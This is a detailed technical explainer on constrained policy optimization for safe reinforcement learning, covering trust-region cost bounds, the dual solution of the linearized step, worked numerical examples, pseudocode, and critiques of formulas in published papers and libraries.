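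*Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) keeps the average KL divergence. Its allowance is

$$T\sqrt{\frac{(T-1)(2T-1)}{3}}\;\epsilon\,\sqrt{\bar D_{KL}(\pi\|\pi')},$$

where $\epsilon$ limits the absolute advantage of every action and $\bar D_{KL}$ is the KL divergence averaged over the $T$ steps. For long episodes the coefficient grows with the square of $T$, just as the discounted one grows with the square of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

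The finite-horizon bound can be far more informative for short episodes. The cart makes only two decisions, so we can set $T=2$ and drop the discounting. The update then raises the expected cost from 1 to 4, and the surrogate predicts 3. The average KL divergence is about 0.020 and the largest cost advantage is 90, which gives an upper bound of about 29. This is still about seven times the true cost, but well below the maximum of 100. The discounted KL bound was above 3,000 for the same change in behaviour.

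## From the bounds to the constrained trust-region update

A designer can turn these bounds into a training method by optimizing them directly. Each update raises the lower bound on return while keeping the upper bound on cost within the limit. With the KL versions of both bounds, the update from the current policy $\pi_k$ solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; L_{\pi_k}(\pi)-\alpha\sqrt{\bar D_{KL}(\pi\|\pi_k)}\quad\text{subject to}\quad L^C_{\pi_k}(\pi)+\beta\sqrt{\bar D_{KL}(\pi\|\pi_k)}\le d,$$

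where $\bar D_{KL}$ is the KL divergence averaged over the states that $\pi_k$ visits, and

$$\alpha=\frac{\sqrt2\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},\qquad \beta=\frac{\sqrt2\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Achiam and colleagues first derive this penalized update, then derive CPO from it. Without the cost constraint, the penalized update closely resembles the algorithm that Schulman and colleagues proved never lowers the return.

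### Why every policy stays feasible

If $\pi_k$ is feasible, it satisfies the constraint in the update problem, because its divergence from itself is zero and its cost surrogate equals its true cost return. The problem therefore has a solution. The left side of the constraint is an upper bound on the cost return of any policy the update selects, so the new policy is also feasible.

The return cannot fall either. The penalized objective equals $J(\pi_k)$ at $\pi_k$, so it is at least $J(\pi_k)$ at the selected policy, where it is also a lower bound on the true return. The same argument applies to every update in training, provided the first policy is feasible. A robot arm that begins with random movements may not have a feasible first policy.

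### Why the steps are tiny

Besides the steep factor $\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$, the penalties contain $\epsilon$ and $\epsilon_C$, which depend on the candidate policy. The simplest way to cover every candidate is to replace $\epsilon$ with $A_{\max}$, the largest absolute advantage of any action in any state. But the surrogate can then gain at most

$$\frac{2A_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi_k}}\big[D_{TV}(\pi\|\pi_k)[s]\big]\le\frac{\sqrt2\,A_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\bar D_{KL}(\pi\|\pi_k)},$$

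while the penalty is $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the right-hand side. For any discount factor above 0.5, the penalty exceeds every possible gain, so the best candidate is always the current policy. The return never falls because the policy never changes.

Computing $\epsilon$ separately for each candidate avoids this standstill, because $\epsilon$ then shrinks with the step, but the steps are still very short. In the two-gate example, with $\gamma=0.99$, a cost limit of 3 and a 0.1 probability of passing each gate, the cart might also earn a reward of 1 for passing both gates, in addition to incurring the cost of 100. The true constraint then allows a probability of up to 0.174 and the penalized cost constraint allows up to 0.1024, but the penalized objective peaks at about 0.10003. At this pace, the cart would need more than 1,700 updates to approach 0.174, even with exact advantages and visit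 frequencies.

### The CPO update

CPO drops both penalties and limits the KL divergence instead:

$$\begin{aligned}\pi_{k+1}=\arg\max_{\pi}\;& L_{\pi_k}(\pi)\\ \text{subject to}\;\;& L^C_{\pi_k}(\pi)\le d,\\ & \bar D_{KL}(\pi\|\pi_k)\le\delta.\end{aligned}$$

The first constraint uses the cost surrogate without a penalty term. Inside the trust region, the update has no penalty for moving away from the current policy, so its step length no longer depends on the worst-case constants. If there are several costs, each has its own surrogate constraint.

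For the cart, with $\delta=0.01$, CPO raises the probability from 0.1 to about 0.2015 in a single update, the highest value that the cost surrogate allows. This is a larger change than a thousand penalized updates would make, but CPO gives up strict feasibility to achieve it. The new cost return is 4.02, about a third over the limit.

### What the trust region still guarantees

Two propositions describe how bad an exact CPO update can be. Proposition 1 concerns return:

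$$J(\pi_{k+1})\ge J(\pi_k)-\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

In a plain trust-region update, the current policy $\pi_k$ is an allowed candidate whose surrogate equals $J(\pi_k)$, so the maximizing policy has a surrogate of at least $J(\pi_k)$. The lower bound on return is at most $\alpha\sqrt\delta$ below the surrogate, so the update can reduce the return by at most $\alpha\sqrt\delta$, as the proposition states. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) had already given a worst-case result of this kind for TRPO.

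Achiam and colleagues state that CPO inherits Proposition 1 because it is a trust-region method. The proof applies to CPO only if $\pi_k$ meets the cost limit. If $\pi_k$ exceeds the limit, it is not feasible, and every feasible policy may have a lower reward surrogate than $\pi_k$.

Proposition 2 concerns cost:

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1})\le d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The update ensures that the new policy's cost surrogate is at most $d$ and its average KL divergence is at most $\delta$. The upper bound on cost adds at most $\beta\sqrt\delta$ to the surrogate, so the new policy's cost is at most $d + \beta\sqrt\delta$. The $\beta\sqrt\delta$ term does not accumulate across updates, because each update limits the surrogate to $d$ again, provided that some policy in the trust region satisfies this constraint.

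The proofs use the trust region only to keep the average KL divergence within $\delta$. Keeping any larger divergence within $\delta$ also ensures this, and *Embedding Safety into RL* (2024) uses this fact to change the trust region's shape while keeping the guarantees.

### How much the guarantee is worth

In Proposition 2, the allowed excess is a coefficient times $\epsilon_C$, the largest absolute value, over all states, of the new policy's average cost advantage. The table gives this coefficient at $\delta=0.01$, and its third column gives a simpler coefficient that doesn't require a trust region.

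| Discount factor | Proposition 2: $\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$ | No trust region: $1/(1-\gamma)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 12.7 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 1,400 | 100 |
| 0.995 | 5,629 | 200 |

The last row uses the settings of Achiam and colleagues' experiments, where the cost limits were 5 or 10 in the circle-running tasks and 0.1 or 0.2 in the tasks where a robot collects apples and must avoid bombs. Suppose that in some state, one action adds an expected one discounted time step to a robot arm's time over the walkway, compared with the alternative, and an update raises that action's probability by 0.05. Then $\epsilon_C$ is at least 0.05, and the guarantee permits an excess of about 281, which is more than the cost return of 200 for an arm that never leaves the walkway.

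The third column comes from the exact identity for the difference in cost returns, which equals an average of the new policy's cost advantages divided by $1-\gamma$. An average cannot exceed the largest value, so the cost return rises by at most $\epsilon_C/(1-\gamma)$ between any two policies, however far apart they are. From a feasible policy at CPO's settings, the bound in Proposition 2 is about 28 times weaker than this limit. It is tighter only when $\delta$ is below $\tfrac12\big((1-\gamma)/\gamma\big)^2$, which is about 0.0000126 at $\gamma=0.995$. The radius in the experiments is roughly 800 times larger, so the proposition gives no useful numerical guarantee for them.

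For the cart, the CPO update exceeded the limit by 1.02, far less than the excess of about 14,200 that Proposition 2 allows.

### What the bound does justify

The propositions are easier to defend as a guide to the form of the update. They show that it makes sense to optimize surrogates within a limit on the average KL divergence, and that a smaller radius slows learning but reduces the possible constraint violation. Achiam and colleagues call CPO a principled approximation to the guaranteed update, and found that it kept the cost return almost exactly at its limit in their simpler tasks.

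Part of this defence does not depend on the theorem, because the surrogates' matching gradients are enough to show that short steps have small errors. The theorem bounds the error for steps of any length, but its constants are too large for the bound to show which lengths are safe.

In *PROSH*, Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025) object that the accuracy of trust-region bounds depends heavily on the size of the region, and that these methods do not formally guarantee a safe update even late in training. The numbers above support this objection at the usual settings. Their alternative modifies the policy's action probabilities using a learned estimate of the lowest future cost the agent can still achieve. Its guarantee is also conditional, in this case on the accuracy of that estimate.

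### ACPO and limits on average cost

*Refined Policy Improvement Bounds for MDPs* (2021) points out that TRPO and its variants perform best with discount factors $\gamma$ close to 1, where the standard bounds degenerate. The paper gives bounds that vary continuously with $\gamma$ and become a bound for average rewards as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

Agnihotri, Jain and Luo (2024), in *ACPO*, carried this approach over to problems with cost limits. ACPO limits the long-run average cost per step, which is often closer to what a designer means by safety, since discounting can favour policies that are safe only in the short term. Write $\bar J_C$ for this average and $d^\pi$ for the share of time that a policy spends in each state in the long run. The identity becomes

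$$\bar J_C(\pi')-\bar J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi'},\,a\sim\pi'}\big[\bar A_C^\pi(s,a)\big],$$

where the cost advantage $\bar A_C^\pi$ now measures how much extra cost an action brings in total, relative to the policy's usual average. No factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ appears. The new policy's state distribution is still unknown, and a lemma limits its shift to a constant $\sigma$ times the average total variation between the policies.

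ACPO's update has the same form as CPO's, with average quantities in place of discounted ones. If the current policy is feasible, the guarantee is

$$\bar J_C(\pi_{k+1})\le d+\sqrt{2\delta}\,\sigma\,\epsilon_C.$$

If the current policy is over its limit, the theorem adds the squared excess to $\delta$. Agnihotri and colleagues define $\sigma$ as the largest value of $1/\sqrt{1-\lambda}$ over all eigenvalues $\lambda \neq 1$ of the policies' transition matrices. An eigenvalue close to 1 means slow mixing.

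This constant appears to be too small. Suppose a robot moves between two rooms. In each room, one action takes it to the other room with probability 0.01 and a second action with probability 0.51. The current policy always chooses the first action. Its second eigenvalue is 0.98, and no policy mixes more slowly, so $\sigma$ is about 7.1. The new policy differs only in the first room, where it chooses the second action 0.1 per cent of the time. The average total variation is 0.0005, and the lemma limits the shift in the state distribution to 0.0035. The actual shift is 0.0122, so the lemma fails as printed.

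Without the square root, the constant would be 50, which is large enough for this example. Kemeny's constant, the expected number of steps to reach a state drawn at random from the long-run distribution, is also large enough. Agnihotri and colleagues had presented $\sigma$ as a tighter replacement for Kemeny's constant.

The average-cost guarantee can be informative even with a constant of 50. ACPO's experiments used $\delta=0.0001$, which would make the coefficient of $\epsilon_C$ about 0.7. The elementary limit for average costs has a coefficient of 1, so the trust region improves on it slightly. But the constant has to cover the slowest-mixing policy, and nobody knows what that constant is for a robot with a neural-network controller.

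Agnihotri and colleagues report that ACPO earned 52.5 per cent more average reward than CPO, with no more constraint violation, on a task where a point robot collects apples. They ran CPO with $\gamma=0.999$ and scored both methods on average reward, which ACPO optimizes. But ACPO violated its constraints more often in two traffic-control tasks.

### e-COP and episodes of fixed length

Many tasks end after a set number of steps, and discounting is then unnecessary. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *e-COP*, start from an identity for episodes of $H$ steps:

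$$J_C(\pi')-J_C(\pi)=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{s_h,a_h\sim\pi'}\big[A^\pi_{C,h}(s_h,a_h)\big].$$

The cost advantage $A^\pi_{C,h}$ counts only costs from the steps left in the episode. The policy can also change with the time step, since the best action for an arm with two steps left may differ from the best action with 200 left.

e-COP replaces the constrained problem with a penalized loss, which includes a quadratic term that begins to act shortly before the cost reaches its limit. Agnihotri and colleagues prove that, with large enough penalty coefficients, the two problems have the same solutions. However, this result concerns problems that average over the new policy's states. The algorithm that they run uses the previous policy's states, as CPO does, and clips the probability ratios instead of imposing a KL limit. They give no bound on the error from that substitution. e-COP therefore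 avoids the $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ factor without offering a worst-case limit on cost to replace Proposition 2.

Adding one would not help much. For the 200-step episodes in e-COP's experiments and an average KL divergence of 0.01, the finite-horizon KL bound from the previous section would allow an error of about 3,250 times the largest absolute cost advantage.

The measured results are more encouraging than the theory. On two tasks in which a robot moves toward a goal past obstacles, with a cost limit of 25, CPO's average final costs were 33.3 and 35.1, and e-COP's were 24.5 and 24.2. CPO earned more reward on both tasks. Each figure is an average of only five runs, and e-COP's 95 per cent intervals extend above the limit.

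### Bounds from 2025 and 2026

*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) extends CPO with a constraint based on Cantelli's inequality, which bounds the probability of large deviations from the mean. Its violation bounds, like CPO's, grow with $1/(1-\gamma)^2$. The paper notes that both sets of bounds omit the error from estimating advantages and cost returns from data.

Assumptions about curvature can give a much smaller allowance. *Constrained Policy Optimization for Provably Fair Order Matching* (2026) considers the straight-line approximation to the cost return as a function of the policy's parameters. If $L_H$ limits the curvature of the true cost return and $\mu$ is a positive lower limit on the eigenvalues of the Fisher matrix $H$, the error is at most

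$$\frac{L_H}{\mu}\,\delta.$$

This allowance shrinks in proportion to $\delta$, whereas the one in Proposition 2 shrinks only in proportion to $\sqrt\delta$ if $\epsilon_C$ stays the same. For the cart, whose only parameter is its passing probability, the curvature is 198 and $H$ is about 0.122, so the allowance is 16 at $\delta=0.01$. In the quadratic approximation, a step to the edge of that trust region would have exactly this error. The allowance from Proposition 2 for the same step is about 56,700.

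The bound can be used only if its constants are known. A long horizon can make $L_H$ large, so the bound may still depend on the discount factor through $L_H$. If changing a neural network's parameters in some direction leaves its actions unchanged, $H$ has a zero eigenvalue and the bound does not apply.

Research on language models has produced finite-horizon results that also apply to costs, although the methods themselves have no cost limit. *Stale but Stable* (2026) gives an exact expression for the surrogate's error. Let $C$ be the total cost of a sequence of $T$ steps, and let $\rho_t$ be the new policy's probability for the action at step $t$ divided by the old policy's. Then

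$$J_C(\pi')-J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[C\sum_{t=1}^T(\rho_t-1)\Big]-\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[C\sum_{t=1}^T(\rho_t-1)\Big(1-\prod_{j=t+1}^T\rho_j\Big)\Big].$$

The first expectation is the change that the surrogate predicts, and the second is its error. In the undiscounted two-gate example, the cart incurs the cost of 100 with probability 0.01 under the old policy. When it incurs this cost, an update from 0.1 to 0.2 makes both ratios equal to 2. The first expectation is then 2 and the second is −1, so the true increase is 2 − (−1) = 3.

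Both expectations use only the old policy's data, so a designer could in principle estimate the error instead of bounding it. But the second contains products of ratios over all the remaining steps, which are the unstable weights the surrogate was meant to avoid.

*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* limits this error without estimating the products. Since no total variation exceeds 1, the effect of later steps cannot exceed a fixed amount. The resulting allowance is four times the largest absolute outcome, multiplied by the sum of the expected total variations at each step. For a given average change per step, the allowance grows linearly with sequence length instead of quadratically. This doesn't help in the two-gate cart example, where the allowance is 44 and the true error is 1, because the
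advantage appears only in long sequences.

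## Solving the linearized step through its dual

The CPO update optimizes every weight in a neural network, and its surrogates and average KL divergence have no simple formula in those weights. Achiam and colleagues therefore approximate them near the current parameters, as TRPO does. With one cost limit, the approximate problem can be solved by finding two numbers.

### The linearized problem

As in TRPO, $x=\theta-\theta_k$ is the change in parameters, $g^Tx$ is the predicted gain in return, and $\tfrac12x^THx$ stands in for the average KL divergence. CPO adds the gradient $b$ of the cost surrogate and the number $c=J_C(\pi_k)-d$, which is negative when the current policy has room to spare and positive when it is over the limit. The linearized step solves

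$$\max_x\; g^Tx\quad\text{subject to}\quad c+b^Tx\le0,\qquad \tfrac12x^THx\le\delta.$$

The trust region is now an ellipsoid centred on the current parameters, and the cost limit is a flat boundary that may cut through it. The best step goes as far as possible in the direction of $g$ without leaving the ellipsoid or crossing the boundary.

One batch of data supplies both gradients. At the current parameters, the derivative of the probability ratio equals the derivative of the log-probability, so

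$$b=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi_k},\,a\sim\pi_k}\big[A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a|s)\big],$$

and $g$ has the same form with the reward advantage. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ is optional in $g$, because multiplying the objective by a constant does not change which step is best. It is essential in $b$. Without it, the constraint would add a change in cost per step to a discounted total, and at $\gamma=0.995$ it would understate every change in cost by a factor of 200.

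### From thousands of unknowns to two

The Lagrangian puts a price on each constraint, $\lambda\ge0$ on the trust region and $\nu\ge0$ on the cost limit:

$$\mathcal L(x,\lambda,\nu)=g^Tx-\lambda\big(\tfrac12x^THx-\delta\big)-\nu\big(c+b^Tx\big).$$

If $x$ satisfies both constraints, neither bracket is positive, so $\mathcal L$ is at least $g^Tx$. The maximum of $\mathcal L$ over all $x$ is therefore an upper bound on the gain from any allowed step. The dual problem is to find the Lagrange multipliers that make this bound as low as possible.

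For fixed prices with $\lambda>0$, the maximum is where the derivative $g-\nu b-\lambda Hx$ is zero:

$$x=\frac1\lambda H^{-1}(g-\nu b).$$

Substituting this step into the Lagrangian eliminates the parameters and leaves the dual function

$$D(\lambda,\nu)=\frac{1}{2\lambda}\big(q-2\nu r+\nu^2s\big)+\lambda\delta-\nu c,$$

$$q=g^TH^{-1}g,\qquad r=g^TH^{-1}b,\qquad s=b^TH^{-1}b.$$

Achiam and colleagues maximize the negative of this function, which gives the same multipliers. Their humanoid robot had a policy network with about 9,000 parameters, but the dual has only two unknowns and depends on the network only through $q$, $r$ and $s$. With $m$ cost limits, the dual has $m+1$ unknowns.

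The problem shrinks this much because the best step is always a combination of two vectors, $H^{-1}g$ and $H^{-1}b$. Moving along any of the thousands of remaining independent directions would increase the KL divergence without changing the predicted return or cost.

The lowest upper bound equals the best gain, a property called strong duality, if the problem is convex and some allowed step lies strictly inside the trust region. The problem is convex because the objective and the cost limit are linear and $H$ is positive semidefinite. Achiam and colleagues assume that $H is positive definite, since otherwise $H^{-1}$ does not exist. If the current policy is feasible, the zero step is allowed and lies strictly inside the trust region because its divergence is zero. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (Zhang, Vuong and Ross, 2020) uses the same argument for a version of the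 update without linearization.

### The closed form

For a given $\lambda$, the dual function is a parabola in $\nu$, with its minimum over non-negative values at

$$\nu=\max\Big(0,\;\frac{r+\lambda c}{s}\Big).$$

If $\nu=0$, the dual function reduces to $q/(2\lambda)+\lambda\delta$. Its minimum is at $\lambda=\sqrt{q/(2\delta)}$, which gives the ordinary TRPO step. If $\nu>0$, substitution gives

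$$D=\frac{\tilde q}{2\lambda}+\lambda\tilde\delta-\frac{rc}{s},\qquad \tilde q=q-\frac{r^2}{s},\qquad \tilde\delta=\delta-\frac{c^2}{2s},$$

with its minimum at $\lambda=\sqrt{\tilde q/(2\tilde\delta)}$. This is the TRPO formula with a smaller gradient term and a smaller radius. Writing out the step shows why:

$$x=-\frac cs\,H^{-1}b+\sqrt{\frac{2\tilde\delta}{\tilde q}}\;H^{-1}\Big(g-\frac rs\,b\Big).$$

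The first term moves the policy to the nearest point on the cost boundary, which uses $c^2/(2s)$ of the allowed KL divergence. The other term uses the remainder, $\tilde\delta$, to move along the boundary in the direction that increases reward most. The quantity $\tilde q$ measures the part of the reward gradient left after removing the part aligned with the cost gradient, and it is never negative, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

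The predicted cost of the TRPO step, $c+r/\lambda$, determines which of the two formulas applies. If it is zero or negative, the TRPO step is the answer, since nothing in the trust region has a larger predicted gain. Otherwise the limit binds and the formula with $\tilde q$ and $\tilde\delta$ applies. Achiam and colleagues' Theorem 2 reaches the same answer in more steps, by optimizing each formula over the range of $\lambda$ where it is valid and then comparing the two values.

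The formula for $x$ fails when $g$ and $b$ are parallel, as they are for the cart at the two gates, whose policy has only one parameter. Then $\tilde q=0$ and $\lambda=0$, so the formula divides zero by zero. The solution is still simple, because the cart moves straight to the cost boundary and gains nothing from the rest of the trust region. Exact alignment is unlikely in a large network unless reward and cost measure nearly the same thing.

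### A worked example

Take a policy with two parameters and

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad g=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix},\quad b=\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix},\quad c=-0.05,\quad\delta=0.02.$$

The trust region is a circle of radius $\sqrt{2\delta}=0.2$. Without a cost limit, the best step would be $(0.2,0)$. This step raises the predicted cost by 0.2, but the limit allows an increase of only 0.05, so the limit binds.

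Here $q=1$, $r=1$ and $s=2$, so $\tilde q=0.5$ and $\tilde\delta=0.019375$. The prices are

$$\lambda=\sqrt{\frac{0.5}{0.03875}}\approx3.59,\qquad \nu=\frac{1-3.59\times0.05}{2}\approx0.41,$$

and the step is

$$x=\frac{1}{3.59}\begin{pmatrix}1-0.41\\-0.41\end{pmatrix}\approx\begin{pmatrix}0.164\\-0.114\end{pmatrix}.$$

The step's components add up to 0.05, so it reaches the cost limit, and its length is 0.2, so it also reaches the edge of the trust region. The change in the second parameter adds no reward, but it lowers the cost, which allows a larger change in the first parameter. Shortening the TRPO step until it met the cost limit would give $(0.05,0)$, with less than a third of the predicted gain.

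Each dual variable gives the approximate increase in predicted gain per unit of relaxation in its constraint. Raising the cost limit by 0.01 would increase the predicted gain by about $0.41\times0.01=0.004$, and raising $\delta$ by 0.001 would increase it by about 0.0036.

### Where the limit cuts the trust region

The nearest point on the cost boundary lies at a KL divergence of $c^2/(2s)$ from the current policy. The boundary reaches the trust region if this divergence is at most $\delta$, and the sign of $c$ shows which side of the boundary the current policy is on. The table shows the example for different values of $c$, with everything else fixed. The boundary touches the circle when $c=\pm0.283$.

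| $c$ | Position of the cost boundary | $\lambda$ | $\nu$ | Step | Predicted gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | Outside the trust region, current policy feasible | 5.00 | 0 | (0.200, 0) | 0.200 |
| −0.25 | Cuts the trust region beyond the TRPO step | 5.00 | 0 | (0.200, 0) | 0.200 |
| −0.05 | Cuts the trust region before the TRPO step | 3.59 | 0.41 | (0.164, −0.114) | 0.164 |
| 0 | Passes through the current policy | 3.54 | 0.50 | (0.141, −0.141) | 0.141 |
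| 0.10 | Cuts the trust region, current policy infeasible | 3.78 | 0.69 | (0.082, −0.182) | 0.082 |
| 0.25 | Cuts the trust region, current policy infeasible | 7.56 | 1.44 | (−0.059, −0.191) | −0.059 |
| 0.30 | Outside the trust region, current policy infeasible | – | – | No allowed step | – |

At $c=-0.30$, the whole trust region satisfies the limit, so CPO takes the same step as TRPO. At $c=-0.25$, part of the trust region violates the limit, but the TRPO step does not.

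When the current policy is infeasible but the trust region reaches the boundary, the same formulas give a single step that is predicted to return the policy to the limit. This step still increases reward at $c=0.10$ but reduces it at $c=0.25$. The limit does not always bind from an infeasible start, because the TRPO step may cross back over the boundary by itself if the reward gradient also points towards lower cost, so that $r$ is negative.

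At $c=0.30$ no step in the trust region is predicted to meet the limit, and CPO uses a recovery step that only lowers cost.

### A factor of two in the published formulas

Achiam and colleagues state the linearized problem with $\tfrac12x^THx\le\delta$, but their printed dual contains $\lambda\delta/2$ where this constraint requires $\lambda\delta$. Their Theorem 2 explicitly uses a different constraint, $x^THx\le\delta$. Both formulas are correct for that constraint, but it allows only half the KL divergence. Achiam's doctoral thesis, *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), reprints the theorem with the same constraint. Replacing $\delta$ with $2\delta$ throughout Theorem 2 corrects the mismatch and gives the formulas above.

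In the worked example, the uncorrected theorem gives the step $(0.122,-0.072)$. This step meets the cost limit, but its KL divergence is only 0.01 and it gains about a quarter less reward.

The slip can also change which case applies, because the uncorrected test is $c^2/s>\delta$ when it should be $c^2/s>2\delta$. At $c=0.25$, $c^2/s$ is 0.031, which lies between $\delta=0.02$ and $2\delta=0.04$. A program using the printed test would therefore treat the limit as impossible to meet, although the table contains a step that meets it. The program would then take a recovery step, for which Achiam and colleagues do print $2\delta$.

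The safe reinforcement learning libraries FSRL and OmniSafe (2023) both use $2\delta$ in their code, but OmniSafe's documentation reprints the mismatched problem and dual.

### Computing the vectors without the matrix

The closed form needs $H^{-1}g$ and $H^{-1}b$. CPO uses the conjugate gradient method, as TRPO does, and runs it once for each vector. To multiply $H$ by a vector $p$ without forming the matrix, the program differentiates the average KL divergence with respect to the parameters, takes the dot product of that gradient with $p$, and differentiates the resulting number again:

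$$Hp=\nabla_\theta\Big(p^T\,\nabla_\theta\bar D_{KL}\Big).$$

Neither differentiation produces anything larger than a vector with one entry per parameter.

As a two-parameter example, let $H$ be diagonal with entries 2 and 1, and let $g=(1,1)$, so the solution of $Hx=g$ is $(0.5,1)$. The method starts at zero and moves along $g$ by the best distance, $2/3$, to reach $(0.667,0.667)$. The remaining error, $g-Hx$, is then $(-0.333,0.333)$. Adding a ninth of the previous direction to this error gives a new direction, $(-0.222,0.444)$, and moving along it does not undo the first correction. A move of 0.75 times this direction reaches $(0.5,1)$.

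FSRL stops after 10 corrections by default, or earlier if the remaining error is tiny. It also adds $0.1p$ to every product, which amounts to adding 0.1 to each diagonal entry of $H$. This damping keeps the matrix invertible even if some change in the parameters does not affect the policy's actions, and it makes the steps somewhat shorter.

Two runs of 10 corrections take 20 matrix-vector products, and FSRL computes two more to obtain $q$, $r$ and $s$. Each product takes about as long as computing a gradient, so one cost limit roughly doubles the work of a TRPO update. Solving the dual takes only a few arithmetic operations. *CAPSULE* (2026), which proposes a control-theoretic alternative, objects to CPO's "substantial computational overhead". The objection has some merit when CPO is compared with methods that need only ordinary gradients, particularly if a fast simulator supplies the data.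 On a real robot, these computations would probably take much less time than collecting the 50,000 or 100,000 time steps that Achiam and colleagues used for each update.

### The full algorithm

The pseudocode below covers one cost limit and uses $\tfrac12x^THx\le\delta$ throughout. The advantage estimates depend on value networks that predict future reward and cost. Achiam and colleagues gave these networks two hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, like the policy network.

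```text
INPUT: initial parameters θ, cost limit d, radius δ, damping ζ

repeat until training ends:

    # Data and estimates
    run policy π_θ and record a batch of trajectories
    estimate the cost return J_C, the advantages A
        and the cost advantages A_C
    g ← gradient of the reward surrogate at θ
    b ← gradient of the cost surrogate at θ
    c ← J_C − d

    # Two linear systems, then three numbers
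    u ← SOLVE(g)                      # approximates H⁻¹g
    w ← SOLVE(b)                      # approximates H⁻¹b
    q ← gᵀu;   r ← gᵀw;   s ← bᵀw

    # Choose the step
    if c > 0 and c² > 2δs:            # limit out of reach
        x ← recovery step
    else:
        λ ← √(q / 2δ);   ν ← 0        # try the TRPO step
        if c + r/λ > 0:               # it would exceed the limit
            λ ← √((q − r²/s) / (2δ − c²/s))
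            ν ← (r + λc) / s
        x ← (u − νw) / λ

    # Check the step and move
    shorten x by line search on the sampled surrogates and KL
    θ ← θ + x
    refit the value networks to the recorded returns and costs

function SOLVE(v):                    # conjugate gradients
    y ← 0;   e ← v;   p ← v
    repeat 10 times, or until e is close to 0:
        z ← ∇(pᵀ ∇ average KL) + ζp   # damped product Hp
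        α ← eᵀe / pᵀz
        y ← y + αp
        e_new ← e − αz
        p ← e_new + (e_newᵀe_new / eᵀe) p
        e ← e_new
    return y
```

If a batch contains no costs, $b$ and $s$ are both zero. Trying the TRPO step before the constrained formula then avoids dividing by zero, provided the policy is under its cost limit. FSRL and OmniSafe treat zero-cost batches as a separate case and also take the TRPO step. Working code needs further safeguards for $q=0$, parallel gradients and a constraint boundary that only just touches the trust region.

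Theorem 2 minimizes its objective, so it uses the gradient of a loss in place of the gradient of reward. This changes the sign of $r$, and the multiplier $\nu$ becomes $(\lambda c-r)/s$. FSRL reverses the sign of $b$ as well, so its formulas remain consistent. OmniSafe's published code appears to be inconsistent, because it still uses $(\lambda c-r)/s$ even though $g$ is the gradient of reward and $b$ the gradient of cost. On the worked example, this code would set $\nu=0$ and propose $(0.2,0)$, leaving only the line search to enforce the limit. With $c=0.10$, it would propose the same step, which raises the cost of a policy that is already over its limit. The line search would then reject every shortened version of the step and leave the policy unchanged.

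FSRL also departs from the derivation by rescaling the computed step to a length of 1 in parameter space, so that the line search alone determines how far the policy moves. Results from a CPO implementation therefore do not always apply to the update that Achiam and colleagues derived.

### Several cost limits

With $m$ costs, let the columns of a matrix $B$ be the cost gradients and let $c$ and $\nu$ be lists of $m$ numbers. The dual function keeps its form:

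$$D(\lambda,\nu)=\frac{1}{2\lambda}\big(q-2r^T\nu+\nu^TS\nu\big)+\lambda\delta-c^T\nu,\qquad r=B^TH^{-1}g,\quad S=B^TH^{-1}B.$$

This requires $m+1$ runs of the conjugate gradient method, one for each gradient. If the binding limits were known in advance, the closed form would still apply, with $r^TS^{-1}r$ in place of $r^2/s$ and $c^TS^{-1}c$ in place of $c^2/s$, restricted to those limits. But any subset of the limits might bind, which gives four possibilities for two costs and 1,024 for ten. A standard convex solver avoids checking them one by one, and it needs little computation because there are so few unknowns. Achiam and colleagues describe this general version, but all their experiments had one constraint.

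*Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (2021) applies the same construction to teams. Each agent linearizes its objective and costs, approximates its KL divergence with a quadratic, and solves the resulting problem through its dual.

Cost limits can also conflict. If one requires a parameter to fall by at least 0.05 and another requires it to rise by at least 0.05, no step satisfies both, even if the trust region contains steps that satisfy each one separately.

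### Fresh and carried-over multipliers

The price $\nu$ plays the same part as the multiplier in the Lagrangian method. Achiam and colleagues built their Lagrangian baseline to make the comparison direct. It used the same trust region and line search as CPO, and its full step was

$$x=\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{(g-\nu_kb)^TH^{-1}(g-\nu_kb)}}\;H^{-1}(g-\nu_kb).$$

CPO's step also has this form whenever it reaches the edge of the trust region. The methods then differ only in the value of $\nu$. CPO computes it from the current $g$, $b$, $c$ and $H$, while the baseline carries it over from the previous update. *CSPO* (2026) lists primal-dual methods and second-order trust-region methods as separate families. These names can be misleading because CPO also solves a dual problem, though it does so completely at each update and then discards the result.

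Suppose the baseline starts the worked example with $\nu=0$. It takes the step $(0.2,0)$, which moves $c$ from −0.05 to 0.15 if the linear prediction is right. At the learning rate of 0.01 that Achiam and colleagues used, the multiplier then rises to 0.0015. With the same gradients and $c=0.15$, CPO would set the multiplier to 0.81. The gap depends on the scale of the costs, and larger violations would move the baseline's multiplier faster.

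Starting the multiplier at a high value is a poor remedy. When Achiam and colleagues started it at 1,000 in tasks with a simple point robot, the robot kept to the limit but could lose substantial return. They add that the multiplier value needed can rise quickly later in training, after the multiplier has come down. Their simulated four-legged robot roughly met its limit until about update 350, when it learned to run, and its constraint cost then spiked before the multiplier had risen enough.

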